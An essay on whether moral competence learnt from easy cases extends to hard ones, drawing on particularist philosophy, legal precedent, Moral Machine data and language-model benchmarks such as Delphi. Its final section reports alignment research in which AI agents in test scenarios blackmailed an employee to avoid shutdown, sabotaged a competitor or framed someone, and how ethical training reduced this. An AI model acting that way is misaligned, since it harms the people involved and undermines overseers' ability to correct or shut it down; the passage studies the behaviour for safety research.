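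Guarini also supports his view with an example about human judgment. A man is stuck in the only exit from a cave, with many people trapped behind him. In one version they can escape only by killing him, in another only by wounding him gravely, and in a third they need only ask him to exert himself a little. Killing him seems much more like wounding him than like asking him to exert himself, even to someone who thinks all three are permissible. This would be hard to explain if the need to save the others had disabled the reason against killing. Such judgments may therefore help to tell a disabled reason from an outweighed one, which the verdict alone can't do.

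### What a small network can show

Guarini calls his network "toy-like", and some of its results show less generalization than they first appear to. Subcase training gave the network targets before each case was complete, so it had presumably received a target for "Jill kills Jack" many times, whenever a longer case began that way. If so, its answer about killing with no further details was closer to recall than to generalization. The unspecified action is a better test because its code was new to the network.

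Guarini also chose the labels. His experiment can show whether a network recovers the pattern in his verdicts, but not whether correct moral verdicts have a pattern. And the cases about burdens don't require any feature to change its role. Suppose that killing counts 5 against an act, freedom from a burden counts 1 in favour, and allowing someone to die counts nothing either way, like the unspecified action. Simple addition then gives these totals:

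| Case | Total | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Killing alone | −5 | Impermissible |
| Unspecified action, freedom from a burden | 1 | Permissible |
| Killing, freedom from a burden | −4 | Impermissible |
| Allowing to die, freedom from a burden | 1 | Permissible |

One would expect each feature to make a separate, steady contribution in a network that had learnt cases like these. To test Dancy's suggestion properly, Guarini would have needed labels under which some feature changed direction or stopped counting, as the borrowing does when the friend has stolen the book. He could then have left some combinations out of the training cases and checked whether the network's outputs for them reflected the change. Guarini says he has not yet done enough analysis to tell whether any features strengthen or weaken others.

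The experiment supports part of what Dancy suggested, since the network learnt to classify new cases without being given a moral rule. But a learner who is given no rule may still end up following one. Once training stops, Guarini's network is itself a finite rule, because roughly 800 connection strengths, if he wired it in the usual way, determine its answer to every case. The same is true of larger networks, and presumably of a person's brain at any given moment. So networks can't show that anyone could learn right and wrong if no finite rule fitted the correct verdicts. They can show that the rule need not be one that anybody could state, or that a philosopher would call a moral principle.

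Learning new features is a further difficulty. A person might know that rape and slavery are wrong without seeing what they have in common, then learn the concept of autonomy and see that both violate it. Guarini points out that his network could not do this. Someone would have to add autonomy to the case descriptions and retrain it. A learner who has mastered only the familiar considerations may have the same problem when a hard case depends on one that nobody has yet put into words.

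### Moral skill

Many particularists describe moral knowledge as a skill. McKeever and Ridge think a wise person must have a kind of mental checklist of what could matter, and they doubt that skill alone would let her judge correctly in a wholly alien culture.

In *Explaining Moral Knowledge*, Leibowitz (2014) replies that skills also extend to new circumstances. An experienced off-road motorcyclist can ride on terrain that differs slightly from any she has practised on. On very unfamiliar terrain, she will probably still do better and learn faster than a beginner. Leibowitz also doubts that knowledge requires a checklist, since we can know that an act is dangerous without knowing everything that could make an act dangerous.

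Leibowitz concedes that moral skill may not extend to a radically different environment. A wise person might have to acquire a new skill there, which would take practice as well as time and information. He imagines Wendy, whose moral judgments are extremely reliable in our normal environment and similar ones, but who can't form any in a radically alien one. Leibowitz thinks we could still call her wise.

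This may be a fair account of wisdom, but it gives little reassurance about hard cases. Wendy's excellent record at home is no evidence that she could judge well somewhere very different. At least she forms no judgment there, whereas someone else with the same record might judge confidently and be wrong. Practice may not help much either, because a motorcyclist who misjudges a slope learns of the mistake by falling off, but a person who misjudges a contested moral question may never find out.

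But most hard cases are not very alien. A dispute about euthanasia involves pain, consent and a doctor's duties, all familiar from easier cases. A skilled judge should notice these considerations and have some idea of how they usually matter, even if she can't tell which should prevail.

A strict holist might not allow even this much. In *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Benedict Smith (2006) describes the worry that if reasons can change from case to case, knowing how a feature counted before gives no support to a belief about how it counts now. Dancy seems to invite this reading when he advises looking "really closely" at the present case rather than away from it to other cases. Smith argues that particularists don't have to treat each case as entirely separate. They should avoid doing so, because if past cases gave no support at all, experience could not make anyone a better judge.

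### How far does competence reach?

Experience evidently helps people judge new moral cases, so moral verdicts must follow some pattern that people can learn. If they do, holism alone doesn't show that easy cases are a poor guide to hard ones.

A defender of the argument can accept that there is a learnable pattern but reply that it may cover only cases like those people have already met. A woman who knows that threats cancel promises can judge thousands of promises she has never heard of, and all of them may be easy cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's first step, that people apply "right" correctly to new cases, is convincing because we are thinking of cases on which people agree. In contested cases, people give incompatible verdicts, so some of them must be applying the word incorrectly. It isn't clear that people have any general competence in contested cases for a pattern to explain.

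It also matters what kind of pattern there is, because a complete table of all possible cases would certainly contain a pattern in one sense. Leibowitz (2008), in *A Defense of a Particularist Research Program*, makes a similar point by naming the set of all right acts "Group-R". An act is right if and only if it belongs to Group-R, but this explains nothing, and nobody could use it to judge a new act.

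A pattern that someone can state is much more useful, but it may be hard to find even for promises. Tsu points out that even a forced promise seems to count if you were forced to promise not to harm innocent people. A promise to strangle a neighbour's cat doesn't count, and neither does one that the other person has asked you not to keep. Guarini calls a list of conditions *surveyable* if it is short enough to use in practical reasoning. He raises the possibility that moral features have strong general tendencies, without which nobody could master morality, but that the full list of exceptions is not surveyable. Generalists would then be right that moral learning depends on something general, and particularists would be right that nobody can write it down as a usable set of principles.

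Premise 4 depends on whether people can learn the pattern from easy cases, which is different from whether they can state it. The parity rule, for example, takes one sentence to state, but a learner who extrapolates from small cases can get larger ones badly wrong.

Easy moral cases can also fit more than one pattern. Suppose Ann thinks murder is wrong because it ends a human life, and Ben thinks it is wrong because the victim wants to live. They agree about every ordinary murder, including those neither has heard of. Then a dying patient, in pain that nobody can relieve, asks a doctor to end her life. Ann's pattern gives a reason against doing so, but Ben's doesn't. Both learnt their patterns from easy cases and applied them successfully to new ones, but ordinary murders can't show which of them is right about the patient.

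## What makes a hard moral case hard?

Moral cases can be hard for several reasons, most of which don't require any feature to count differently than it does in easy cases. Practice on easy cases should help when a case is hard because it needs a long calculation or involves many considerations. Practice helps least when the easy cases are consistent with two incompatible answers to the hard one, which can happen whether or not holism is true.

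### Long chains and long lists

Suppose a clinic has £60,000 and wants to save as many children's lives as it can. It could spend £20 each to vaccinate 3,000 children against a disease that one in 100 of them would otherwise catch. The vaccine prevents 80% of infections, and one infected child in eight dies, so vaccination would prevent 24 infections and three deaths. Or the clinic could spend £5 each on bed nets for 12,000 children, one in 200 of whom would otherwise catch malaria. A net halves the risk, and one infected child in 15 dies, so the nets would prevent 30 infections but only two deaths.

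Someone who stopped one step early would choose the nets. The moral part of the problem, that it is better to save three children than two, is easy, and the rest is arithmetic. The case has compositional structure, so practice should help as it does in mathematics, as long as the practice includes combining the steps. People who accept the figures will agree on the verdict once someone does the sum. Disputes about real policies can last much longer because the figures are uncertain, but more evidence can often settle them.

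Other cases are hard because many things matter at once. For example, a woman is deciding whether her father should move into a care home. She has promised him that he can stay in his house, and his friends live nearby, but he has fallen twice, her brother is too ill to help, and her own children need her. She may know which way each consideration counts and still find it hard to judge them together.

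If such features interact only in small groups, the case is compositional and she can learn what she needs from simpler cases, although small mistakes will still add up. Suppose there are 16 considerations and she misjudges the weight of each by 0.5. Her total will typically be wrong by about 0.5 × √16 = 2 if her errors are random, but it will be wrong by 0.5 × 16 = 8 if they all favour the same option.

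### Close calls

A doctor has one hospital bed and two patients. The reasons for admitting the first patient weigh 10.2 and the reasons for admitting the second weigh 10, so she should admit the first. If her estimate of each weight has a random error of about 0.5, she will choose correctly about 61% of the time. If the weights were 10 and 8, she would be right more than 99% of the time. The two cases have the same compositional structure, but the close one requires much more precise judgment.

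Easy cases do little to improve that precision, because a doctor with these errors nearly always gets them right and so has little chance to notice her errors. Even if she halved her errors, she would get the close case right only about 71% of the time. A mistake in a close case is less serious, though, because the worse choice is only slightly worse. People who disagree about such a case can usually agree that it is close, whereas in disputes about abortion each side often thinks the other is badly wrong.

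### Options on a par

Some choices stay hard even when one option improves. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Ruth Chang gives the example of choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie when all that matters is which tastes better to you. You try both and decide that neither tastes better. If they were equally tasty, a dollop of cream that improved the pie would make it tastier than the sorbet. But you may find that the cream improves the pie and the pie still tastes no better than the sorbet. In that case, the sorbet and the plain pie were not equally tasty.

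Chang concludes that the two desserts are *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. She says the difference between them has a size but favours neither dessert. Ignorance doesn't explain why the choice is hard, because you are the authority on what tastes better to you. The lack of a common unit of value doesn't explain it either. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, yet the achievement clearly adds more to a person's life.

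Chang's main examples are personal, such as choosing between careers in philosophy and law. A possible moral example is whether scarce health resources should go to the people who are worst off or to those who would benefit most, from Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices*. Suppose a health service can either give ten gravely ill patients a few more months or cure sixty people of a milder illness. If these options are on a par, adding an eleventh gravely ill patient would improve the first option without making it better than the second.

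A single score for each option can't represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is higher, but a finite rule can. Suppose we score each option on how much it helps the worst off and how much benefit it produces. Treating the gravely ill patients scores 5 and 2, and the cure scores 2 and 5. Suppose also that helping the worst off can reasonably get anywhere from 40% to 60% of the weight, and that one option is better only if its total is higher on every reasonable weighting.

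| Option | Total at 40% | Total at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Treat ten gravely ill patients | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Treat eleven gravely ill patients | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Cure sixty people of a milder illness | 3.8 | 3.2 |

Treating eleven patients is better than treating ten on every weighting, but neither is better or worse than the cure. The case is therefore compositional, even though the rule doesn't determine which option is best.

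A learner whose easy cases always had a best option might never learn to answer "neither". It also couldn't safely infer how two options compare from how each compares with a third. For example, the pie with cream and the plain pie are each on a par with the sorbet, but the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) argue that this makes parity a considerable extra challenge for robots.

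Chang thinks that a person whose options are on a par can give herself a new reason by committing to one of them. If one person commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy and another to the financial security of law, each could then have most reason to follow the career she chose. Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that fully autonomous robots can't create reasons in this way. If some moral choices are like this, two people could choose differently without either being mistaken, so there would be no single right verdict for practice on easy cases to lead to.

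Parity is controversial. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that of any two things we can call better or worse, one must be at least as good as the other, which rules out parity as a fourth relation. They base this on how comparative words work in ordinary language. Some of their arguments assume that anything good is better than anything that isn't good, which would mean that two options that can't be ranked must be both good or both not good. Risberg and Carlsson (2024) reply to those arguments in *In defense of value incomparability*. If Dorr and colleagues are right, apparent cases of parity may be close calls that people can't judge precisely enough.

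### New combinations

An elderly woman with severe dementia has pneumonia. Years ago, when she could still make her own decisions, she signed a statement refusing antibiotics if she was ever in this condition. Now she seems happy, enjoys her visitors, and wants the medicine. Should her doctor give it to her?

Simpler cases are easier to judge:

| Did she refuse earlier? | Can she make the decision now? | Does she want treatment now? | Should the doctor treat her? |
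|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No, she is unconscious | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Disputed |

At least two rules fit the first three cases. One is that a present wish for treatment always cancels an earlier refusal. The other is that it does so only if the patient can still make the decision. Both rules are short and finite, so the disputed case is compositional under either. But they imply opposite verdicts on it, and the first three cases don't settle which rule is right. The argument from holism depends on this kind of difficulty, because the dispute is about whether a reason loses its force in a new combination.

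Another easy case might help. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him. When he heard the song, he lost his judgment and begged them to untie him. They were right to refuse, which suggests that a present wish doesn't always cancel an earlier decision. But someone who thinks the doctor should treat the woman can point out that Ulysses soon recovered and was glad they had refused, whereas she will never recover her judgment. People may then disagree about whether this other difference matters.

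### Different starting points

People who reason in the same way can also reach different verdicts because they start from different assumptions. Suppose that keeping hens in cages benefits customers by 100 units in total, by making eggs cheaper, and harms the hens by 500. Clara gives a hen's suffering the same weight as a person's, so her total is 100 − 500 = −400, and she thinks the cages are wrong. Tom gives it a tenth of the weight, so his total is 100 − 50 = 50, and he thinks they are acceptable.

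Clara and Tom each follow a simple compositional rule, and reasons don't change direction under either rule. They also agree about many easy cases. If a man tortures a cat for fun, with his pleasure worth 5 and the cat's suffering 500, Clara's total is −495 and Tom's is −45. Both totals are negative, so learning that the torture is wrong doesn't help anyone choose between their views.

In a different easy case, 20 people each get the same pleasure from watching the torture. Tom's total would then be 100 − 50 = 50, and his rule would make the torture permissible. Almost nobody would accept that, so Tom has a reason to reconsider. He could keep his view about how much animals count by saying that pleasure in cruelty counts for nothing. But then pleasure would be a reason in some cases and not in others, as holists believe.

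### The violinist step by step

Some hard moral arguments are chains of mostly easy steps. Thomson's argument about the kidnapped violinist is one example. Together with the conclusion about abortion that many people draw from it, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. You may disconnect yourself from the violinist, although he will die.
2. He is a person with a right to life.
3. So a person's right to life doesn't always outweigh someone else's right to decide what happens to her own body.
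4. A common argument against abortion assumes that it always does.
5. So that argument fails, even if a fetus is a person.
6. Some pregnancies are like the kidnapping in every way that matters.
7. So a woman may end those pregnancies.

Steps 3 and 5 follow from the earlier steps, because one exception is enough to refute "always". Step 1 is the easy case, though a few people reject even that. Most of the dispute is about the analogy in step 6. Someone who rejects the analogy can still accept step 5, which says only that one argument against abortion fails.

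Critics of the analogy also say that disconnecting the violinist lets him die, whereas most abortions kill the fetus, or that the violinist is a stranger, whereas the fetus is the woman's own child. Thomson answered the point about voluntary acts with another story, in which people grow from seeds that drift through the air. A woman who doesn't want children fits the best screens she can buy to her windows, but one screen has a flaw, and a seed takes root in her carpet. Thomson thinks the seed has no right to stay, even though the woman could have avoided the risk by living with sealed windows or bare floors.

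Practice in logic would help a learner with steps 3 and 5, but not with step 6. Each objection to the analogy is that some feature makes a moral difference. To assess these objections, the learner would need to know what moral difference, if any, each feature makes in pregnancy, and the violinist's case alone doesn't show that.

### Following and distinguishing precedents

Courts face a similar problem when they decide whether an earlier decision applies to a new case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes a case in which a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The manufacturer was liable even though she had no contract with it. It isn't obvious whether the decision covers only drinks, everything people consume, or any product that could injure someone if its maker was careless.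 A court's reasoning usually favours one reading, but not always clearly.

Courts can also *distinguish* a precedent, or decline to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. Suppose a trustee wrongly gives Rosa a painting that he holds for someone else. Rosa hasn't paid for it, but she doesn't know that the trustee is breaking his trust. A court orders her to return it. Later, Sam receives a painting in the same way and uses it as security for a loan. The court may let Sam keep it because he relied on the gift and would now be worse off without it. The new ruling must keep all the conditions of the old one, add at least one more, and still give the same result in Rosa's case.

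If precedents are rules, it is puzzling that even lower courts can narrow them like this. The legal philosopher Grant Lamond proposed instead that a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must treat as correct. Horty, whose default logic allows reasons to vary under fixed rules, developed this idea into an exact model. In the model, each decision ranks the reasons behind it above the reasons on the losing side, and later decisions must be consistent with all the rankings so far. The decision against Rosa establishes this ranking:

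trust property, breach of trust, no payment > trustee's legal power to transfer it, recipient's good faith

If the next recipient has only the two reasons on the right in his favour, and all three on the left count against him, he must return the painting. Sam has a further reason on his side, his reliance on the gift. No earlier court has ranked that combination, so the court is free to decide either way. If Sam wins, it adds another ranking:

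trustee's legal power, good faith, reliance > trust property, breach of trust, no payment

The court couldn't have decided for Sam on good faith alone. Rosa acted in good faith too, so that would reverse the first ranking.

In this model, a decision carries over to every case in which the winning side has at least the same reasons and the losing side has no new ones. A single new reason on the losing side can leave the new case undecided. No reason favours a different side in the second case, since good faith favours the recipient in both. A precedent can therefore fail to settle a new case even if atomism about reasons is true.

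Courts often have to follow an earlier decision even if they think it was wrong, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but a person can usually just change her mind about a moral question. Her past moral verdicts are evidence of how reasons rank, and they are only as reliable as the judgment that produced them.

### Are contested cases mostly disputes about roles?

A particularist can accept that moral cases are hard for many reasons and reply that most of these reasons don't explain lasting disagreement. Informed people can do the clinic's arithmetic, and they can often agree that a choice is close. The cases they keep disputing are mostly those in which they disagree about a feature's role, such as whether an earlier refusal keeps its force after the onset of dementia, or whether a voluntary act gives a fetus a claim on a woman's body. So changes of role could be rare in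 moral life as a whole but common in hard cases.

Legal practice gives this answer some support. Kellogg observes in *The Snake and the Roundabout* that barristers often reverse the valence of each other's arguments in close cases that no settled rule decides. He imagines an accident at one of the first roundabouts, before anyone had agreed who should give way. Ms Quickly dashes in and a lorry hits her. Her barrister might mention her spotless driving record, and the lorry driver's might answer that such a good driver should have known better.

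The generalist's best reply is that people can disagree about a feature's role without that role changing from case to case. Clara and Tom disagree about how much a hen's suffering counts, but each thinks it counts the same way everywhere. Both rules about the woman's refusal are also general, and one of them may be true. Barristers are trying to win, so their arguing for opposite valences doesn't show that a reason can have either. People on both sides of moral disputes also appeal to simpler cases, such as Ulysses and the seeds, which would be pointless if nothing carried over to harder ones.

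Kellogg thinks particularism and generalism describe successive stages of inquiry. As accidents at roundabouts continued, cautious drivers would have begun to wait, and courts would have paid less attention to a driver's character or reasons for hurrying. Eventually a rule gave priority to vehicles already in the roundabout. He thinks repeated cases of medically assisted suicide have similarly changed which reasons people consider, for example by drawing attention to living wills and protections for patients.

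This shows how a community can settle on a rule, but not that the rule is morally correct. Drivers needed some shared rule, and agreeing on one was much of what made it the right rule to follow. Agreement about assisted suicide wouldn't make the agreed view right in the same way.

The generalist is right that lasting disputes are not in themselves evidence for holism. But a learner choosing between rival rules needs easy cases in which the rules imply different verdicts, which is why ordinary murders couldn't show whether Ann's view or Ben's was correct. The case of the cat and its 20 spectators provides such a test for Tom's original rule. The Ulysses case, however, doesn't settle what the doctor should do, because Ulysses lost his judgment only temporarily, while the woman's loss is permanent.

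## What do tests on people and on language models show?

People's moral verdicts are mostly close to a sum of a few factors, with smaller corrections where the factors interact. Language models can match these verdicts in new cases that resemble their training cases, and some moral training also improves their behavior in quite different settings. It is much less clear whether a learner that handles cases with few relevant features well would also do well on cases with many.

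### Whom should the car save?

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill when it can't save everyone. Its designers collected about forty million decisions from more than two hundred countries. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analyses about 15 million of them, all from dilemmas in which an empty car must either stay in its lane and kill one group of pedestrians or swerve and kill another. The groups are drawn from twenty kinds of character, such as girls, female doctors, criminals and dogs, who may be crossing legally, illegally, or where there is no signal.

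Agrawal and colleagues started with an additive rule, in which each kind of character has a fixed value and a group's total is the sum of its members' values. The rule subtracts a penalty if the car has to swerve to save the group, and another if the group is crossing illegally. The larger a group's lead over the other, the more likely people are to save it, with a one-point lead corresponding to a 73% chance. Agrawal and colleagues compared this rule with simpler and more complex ones, and with a neural network free to find any pattern in the data.

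| Rule | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties only | 63.0% |
| Characters' values only | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties | 75.6% |
| Values, penalties, comparisons between groups, and combinations of up to three factors | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The additive rule has 22 adjustable numbers and the network has more than 3,000, yet the network's advantage was only 1.2 percentage points. No rule could predict every choice, because people who face the same dilemma often disagree. Even predicting the majority's choice in every dilemma would be right only 80.4% of the time. With small amounts of data, the additive rule did better than the network. A learner who has seen few cases may therefore do well to assume that reasons add up, even if that isn't exactly true.

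However, some of the errors behind this average are large. In one kind of dilemma, the car can either kill a person who is crossing illegally or swerve and kill an animal that is crossing legally. In one dilemma of this kind, about 30% of participants chose to kill the person, but the additive rule predicted about 70%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between a person and an animal. Most participants seem to have given those considerations much less weight when the choice was between a person and an animal.

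Agrawal and colleagues repaired the rule by adding a feature for dilemmas that set humans against animals, and others for contrasts such as old against young. They estimate that these features are at least as complex as interactions among twenty of the original features, since a learner has to check every character to detect such a contrast. But someone who already has the concept of a human being can treat "humans against animals" as one feature, so the interaction order depends on how we describe the cases, as it did with the borrowed book.

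Noise is also easy to mistake for an exception. In one dilemma, the car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. More than 99% of the 649 participants chose to kill the people. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% made that choice. The data were presumably faulty, since no feature of the case explains the difference. Agrawal and colleagues avoided this mistake by looking for cases where the additive rule's predictions differed from the network's, rather than from the raw data. A moral learner who treated every surprising verdict as an exception would learn many exceptions that don't exist.

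### Three interactions in people's verdicts

Agrawal and colleagues then ran three new experiments, recording their predictions in advance. In the first, participants chose whether to save a human or a dog, and they saved criminals between 11% and 28% less often than they saved other people. The model already gave criminals a lower value than other humans, but it predicted choices well only when it also dropped the general preference for humans over animals when the human was a criminal. A holist could call being a criminal a disabler, because it seems to cancel some of what being human normally counts for in someone's favour.

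The second experiment directly tests whether people add up the values of the individuals in each group. If a younger woman is added to both sides of a choice between a child and an old woman, her value appears in both totals, so under the additive rule the choice shouldn't change. It mostly didn't change when the child was crossing legally or there was no signal, but when the child was crossing illegally, participants were usually less willing to save the child's group once it included an adult. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people hold an adult, but not a child, responsible for breaking the rules of the road.

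This effect requires at least three features: a child, an adult in the same group, and an illegal crossing. Someone who had judged only children crossing alone would have no direct evidence of it. But she might well predict it if she knew from other cases that adults are more responsible than children for what they do.

In the third experiment, when there was no crossing signal, participants treated a man or a fat person in the car's path almost as though they were crossing illegally. They treated women and athletes more leniently, as about halfway between legal and illegal. Few people would defend this interaction between the signal and a pedestrian's sex or fitness. Agrawal and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which people give the benefit of the doubt to those they already want to save.

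People's verdicts contain interactions, some of which look like changes in a reason's role, but a fairly short rule can describe most of what is predictable in those verdicts. The rule covers only one kind of question, with the same few considerations each time, so we can't infer from it whether verdicts about promises, loyalty or consent would be as close to additive.

### Trading civilians against soldiers

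In the Moral Machine, people must save one side or the other. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, let 1,745 people choose something in between. In their dilemma, country A is certain to defeat country B and can end the war sooner by bombing B's civilians. In one version, six million soldiers will die if A doesn't bomb at all. For every four civilians A kills, about six fewer soldiers will die, and killing four million civilians will end the war at once.

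Each person judged 21 versions with different numbers. In the basic story, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. Everyone also judged all 21 versions with one fact changed. For some people the civilians supported the war, and for the others the soldiers had volunteered.

At least once, 71% of the participants chose a compromise, in which some civilians die and some soldiers do too. Guzmán and colleagues found a formula that describes the average answers. If *c* is the number of civilians spared and *s* the number of soldiers saved, both in millions, then the rightness of an outcome is approximately

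√(*αc*) + √((1 − *α*)*s*),

where *α* is the weight on civilians. Because of the square roots, sparing the first million civilians matters more than sparing the fourth. A plain weighted sum would nearly always favour one extreme or the other, but this formula often favours a compromise.

The weight *α* was 0.61 in the basic story, 0.49 when the civilians supported the war and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. The rest of the formula hardly changed. For the version with six million soldiers at risk, it picks out these outcomes as the most right:

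| Story | Weight on civilians | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians support the war | 0.49 | 1.6 million | 3.7 million |
| Neither group is willing | 0.61 | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
| Soldiers volunteered | 0.80 | 2.9 million | 1.6 million |

A civilian life counts for more in one story than in another, but it always counts in favour of sparing the civilians. Ross expected this pattern, in which circumstances change a reason's weight but not its direction. The pattern also fits a finite rule, so someone who knew the formula and the three weights could predict the average answer for numbers she had never seen.

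Individual participants were also very consistent. Suppose a participant would rather spare two million civilians and save three million soldiers than spare three million civilians and save one and a half million soldiers. If she later picks the second outcome when the first is also available, she contradicts herself. Across the 21 versions, a participant could contradict herself up to 152 times, and someone answering at random would typically do so 61 times. In the basic story, 71% of participants never contradicted themselves.

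Guzmán and colleagues take this as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that some moral judgments come from an emotional alarm that people can't weigh against anything else. Greene replied that his theory allows for compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that the theory can't explain compromises as consistent as these. Whichever theory is right, the consistency suggests that most people were applying something like a stable rule within each story.

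Nobody in the experiment judged a war in which both the civilians supported it and the soldiers had volunteered. That would have been a small test of whether judgments about simple cases predict judgments about a more complicated one. Civilian support lowered the weight on civilians by 0.12, and volunteering raised it by 0.19. If the two effects add up, the weight with both should be 0.61 − 0.12 + 0.19 = 0.68. A very different result would show that the two factors interact, which neither of the simpler cases could show.

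### Delphi and everyday acts

An early attempt to teach moral judgment to a language model produced Delphi. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained it on a collection of 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations. Small changes in context often changed its answers in sensible ways:

| Situation | Delphi's answer |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | It's wrong |
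| Killing a bear to save a child | It's okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |
| Skipping work | It is wrong |
| Skipping work when you are sick | It's okay |
| Skipping work when you pretend to be sick | It's bad |
| Skipping optional work because you feel lazy | It's okay |

The second and third situations differ by one word, so Delphi wasn't just responding to the mention of a child. It had learnt that saving a child can justify a killing but pleasing a child can't. Its makers chose these examples, though, and nearly everyone would agree about them.

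Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) report more systematic results in a later paper on the same project, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. Delphi's answers matched people's labels for 92.8% of situations it hadn't trained on. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, matched 79.5% without examples to learn from. The comparison provides little evidence about current models, and Delphi had the advantage of training on labels from the same collection.

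Jiang and colleagues also compared training Delphi only on simple descriptions, such as "speaking", with training it on a mix of simple descriptions and more complex ones, such as "speaking loudly in a library". Delphi scored 87.1% with the simple set and 89.7% with the mixed set, although the mixed set was one-seventh the size. Training on combinations seems to help here, as in mathematics and code.

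But this did not quite test whether a learner can generalize from cases with few moral features to cases with many. Jiang and colleagues measured complexity by sentence structure. By that measure, "Speaking to my cousin in the kitchen on Tuesday" is complex, though little is at stake, while "perjury" is simple, though it implies both a lie and an oath. Delphi may also have learnt a good deal about complex situations before its moral training began. It started from a model that had already been trained on a vast amount of text and on common-sense questions, and it reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the moral examples.

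The test situations also came from the same collection as the training ones, so it is unclear how much of Delphi's success was with new combinations of features and how much was with new wording. If a model has learnt that it's fine to skip work when you are sick, "staying home from the office with flu" is the same case reworded. "Pretending to be sick to avoid helping your boss defraud pensioners" is a new combination, because the pretence now serves to avoid a wrong. A model could judge reworded cases very well and still fail on new combinations like this one.

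*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) raised a related problem soon after Delphi appeared. It questions whether anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like, let alone show that Delphi's collection was one. It also points out that many of the judgments aren't moral. For example, Delphi's answer that it's bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy is sound health advice. A high score on such a mixture could hide much weaker results on situations where moral reasons conflict.

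### Agreement and correctness

All these studies measure how people judge, or how well a rule or model predicts their judgments, not whether the judgments are right. If participants undervalue criminals or fat people out of prejudice, a model that copies them perfectly will copy the prejudice. Jiang and colleagues say they don't endorse every judgment in their collection, most of which came from educated white Americans. They also say that Delphi picked up biases and learned little about other cultures.

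This matters less in easy cases, because wide agreement among informed people is usually good evidence that they are right. In contested cases, a label may record only which side had a small majority. A model could then score well by learning which view is more popular among the labelers. It could also lose marks for being right when most of them were wrong.

Much of the research has this limitation. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that assess the ethical competence of language models, and found that these focus mainly on whether a model matches human judgments about carefully chosen scenarios. Some newer tests assess more than the verdict. *MoReBench* (2025), for example, evaluates the process of a model's moral reasoning and allows for more than one moral outlook.

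Looking at reasons is an improvement, because two learners can agree on every easy case for different reasons, as Ann and Ben did about murder. A test that asked them why murder is wrong could tell them apart before they considered the case of the dying patient. It would work less well if the reasons a learner gives aren't the ones that led to its verdict. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a recent model from Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A good written argument from such a model is weaker evidence of how it reached its verdict.

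### Training that changes conduct

The best evidence that moral training can carry over to a different setting comes from work on how models behave. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's models in fictional situations that tempt an AI agent to do something seriously wrong. In one, the agent learns that the employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime.

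The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting the temptation in similar situations. This reduced its rate of misbehavior in tests only from 22% to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also reasoned explicitly about its ethical obligations, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

A different kind of training used examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma, typically one where breaking a rule or evading oversight would serve a reasonable goal, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The AI faced no temptation itself and had no tools to act with, yet this training also cut misconduct to about 1%, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. It also produced the best results on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour, whereas training on situations like the test had not reduced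 misconduct on such audits.

The content of the advice was crucial. In the final step of preparing these examples, a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no such training. The unrevised advice had the same new setting, so the setting can't explain the success. Kutasov and colleagues think the revised answers taught the model to reason about ethics instead of merely showing it what to do, though they admit they don't fully understand why their methods work.

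This result is an encouraging sign that moral training may generalize, because the training still helped when the format, the task and the AI's own role all changed. By contrast, when Lin and colleagues changed only the format of a planning problem, their models lost most of what they had learnt.

But if difficulty is measured by how much people disagree, the model was trained on hard cases and tested on easy ones, whereas the argument is about generalizing from easy cases to hard ones. The users' dilemmas were ethically ambiguous, while hardly anyone thinks that an AI should blackmail an employee to avoid a shutdown. The model's original failure also wasn't obviously one of judgment. In a typical example, it wrote that using the affair could be considered blackmail, called the matter a grey area, and went ahead because the stakes were high. It needed to give more weight to a reason it had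 already identified. That is a real improvement in conduct, but it doesn't show whether the model would give better verdicts about dementia or abortion.

Some evidence also suggests that a model's good conduct can depend on morally irrelevant details. When Kutasov and colleagues changed the name of the AI in one of the stories from Claude to something else, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often. They suspect that it then stopped seeing itself as the character its training had shaped, and fell back on what it had learnt from science fiction about how AIs behave. In holist terms, the name had become an enabler for the model's moral reasons, a role no moral view would give it.

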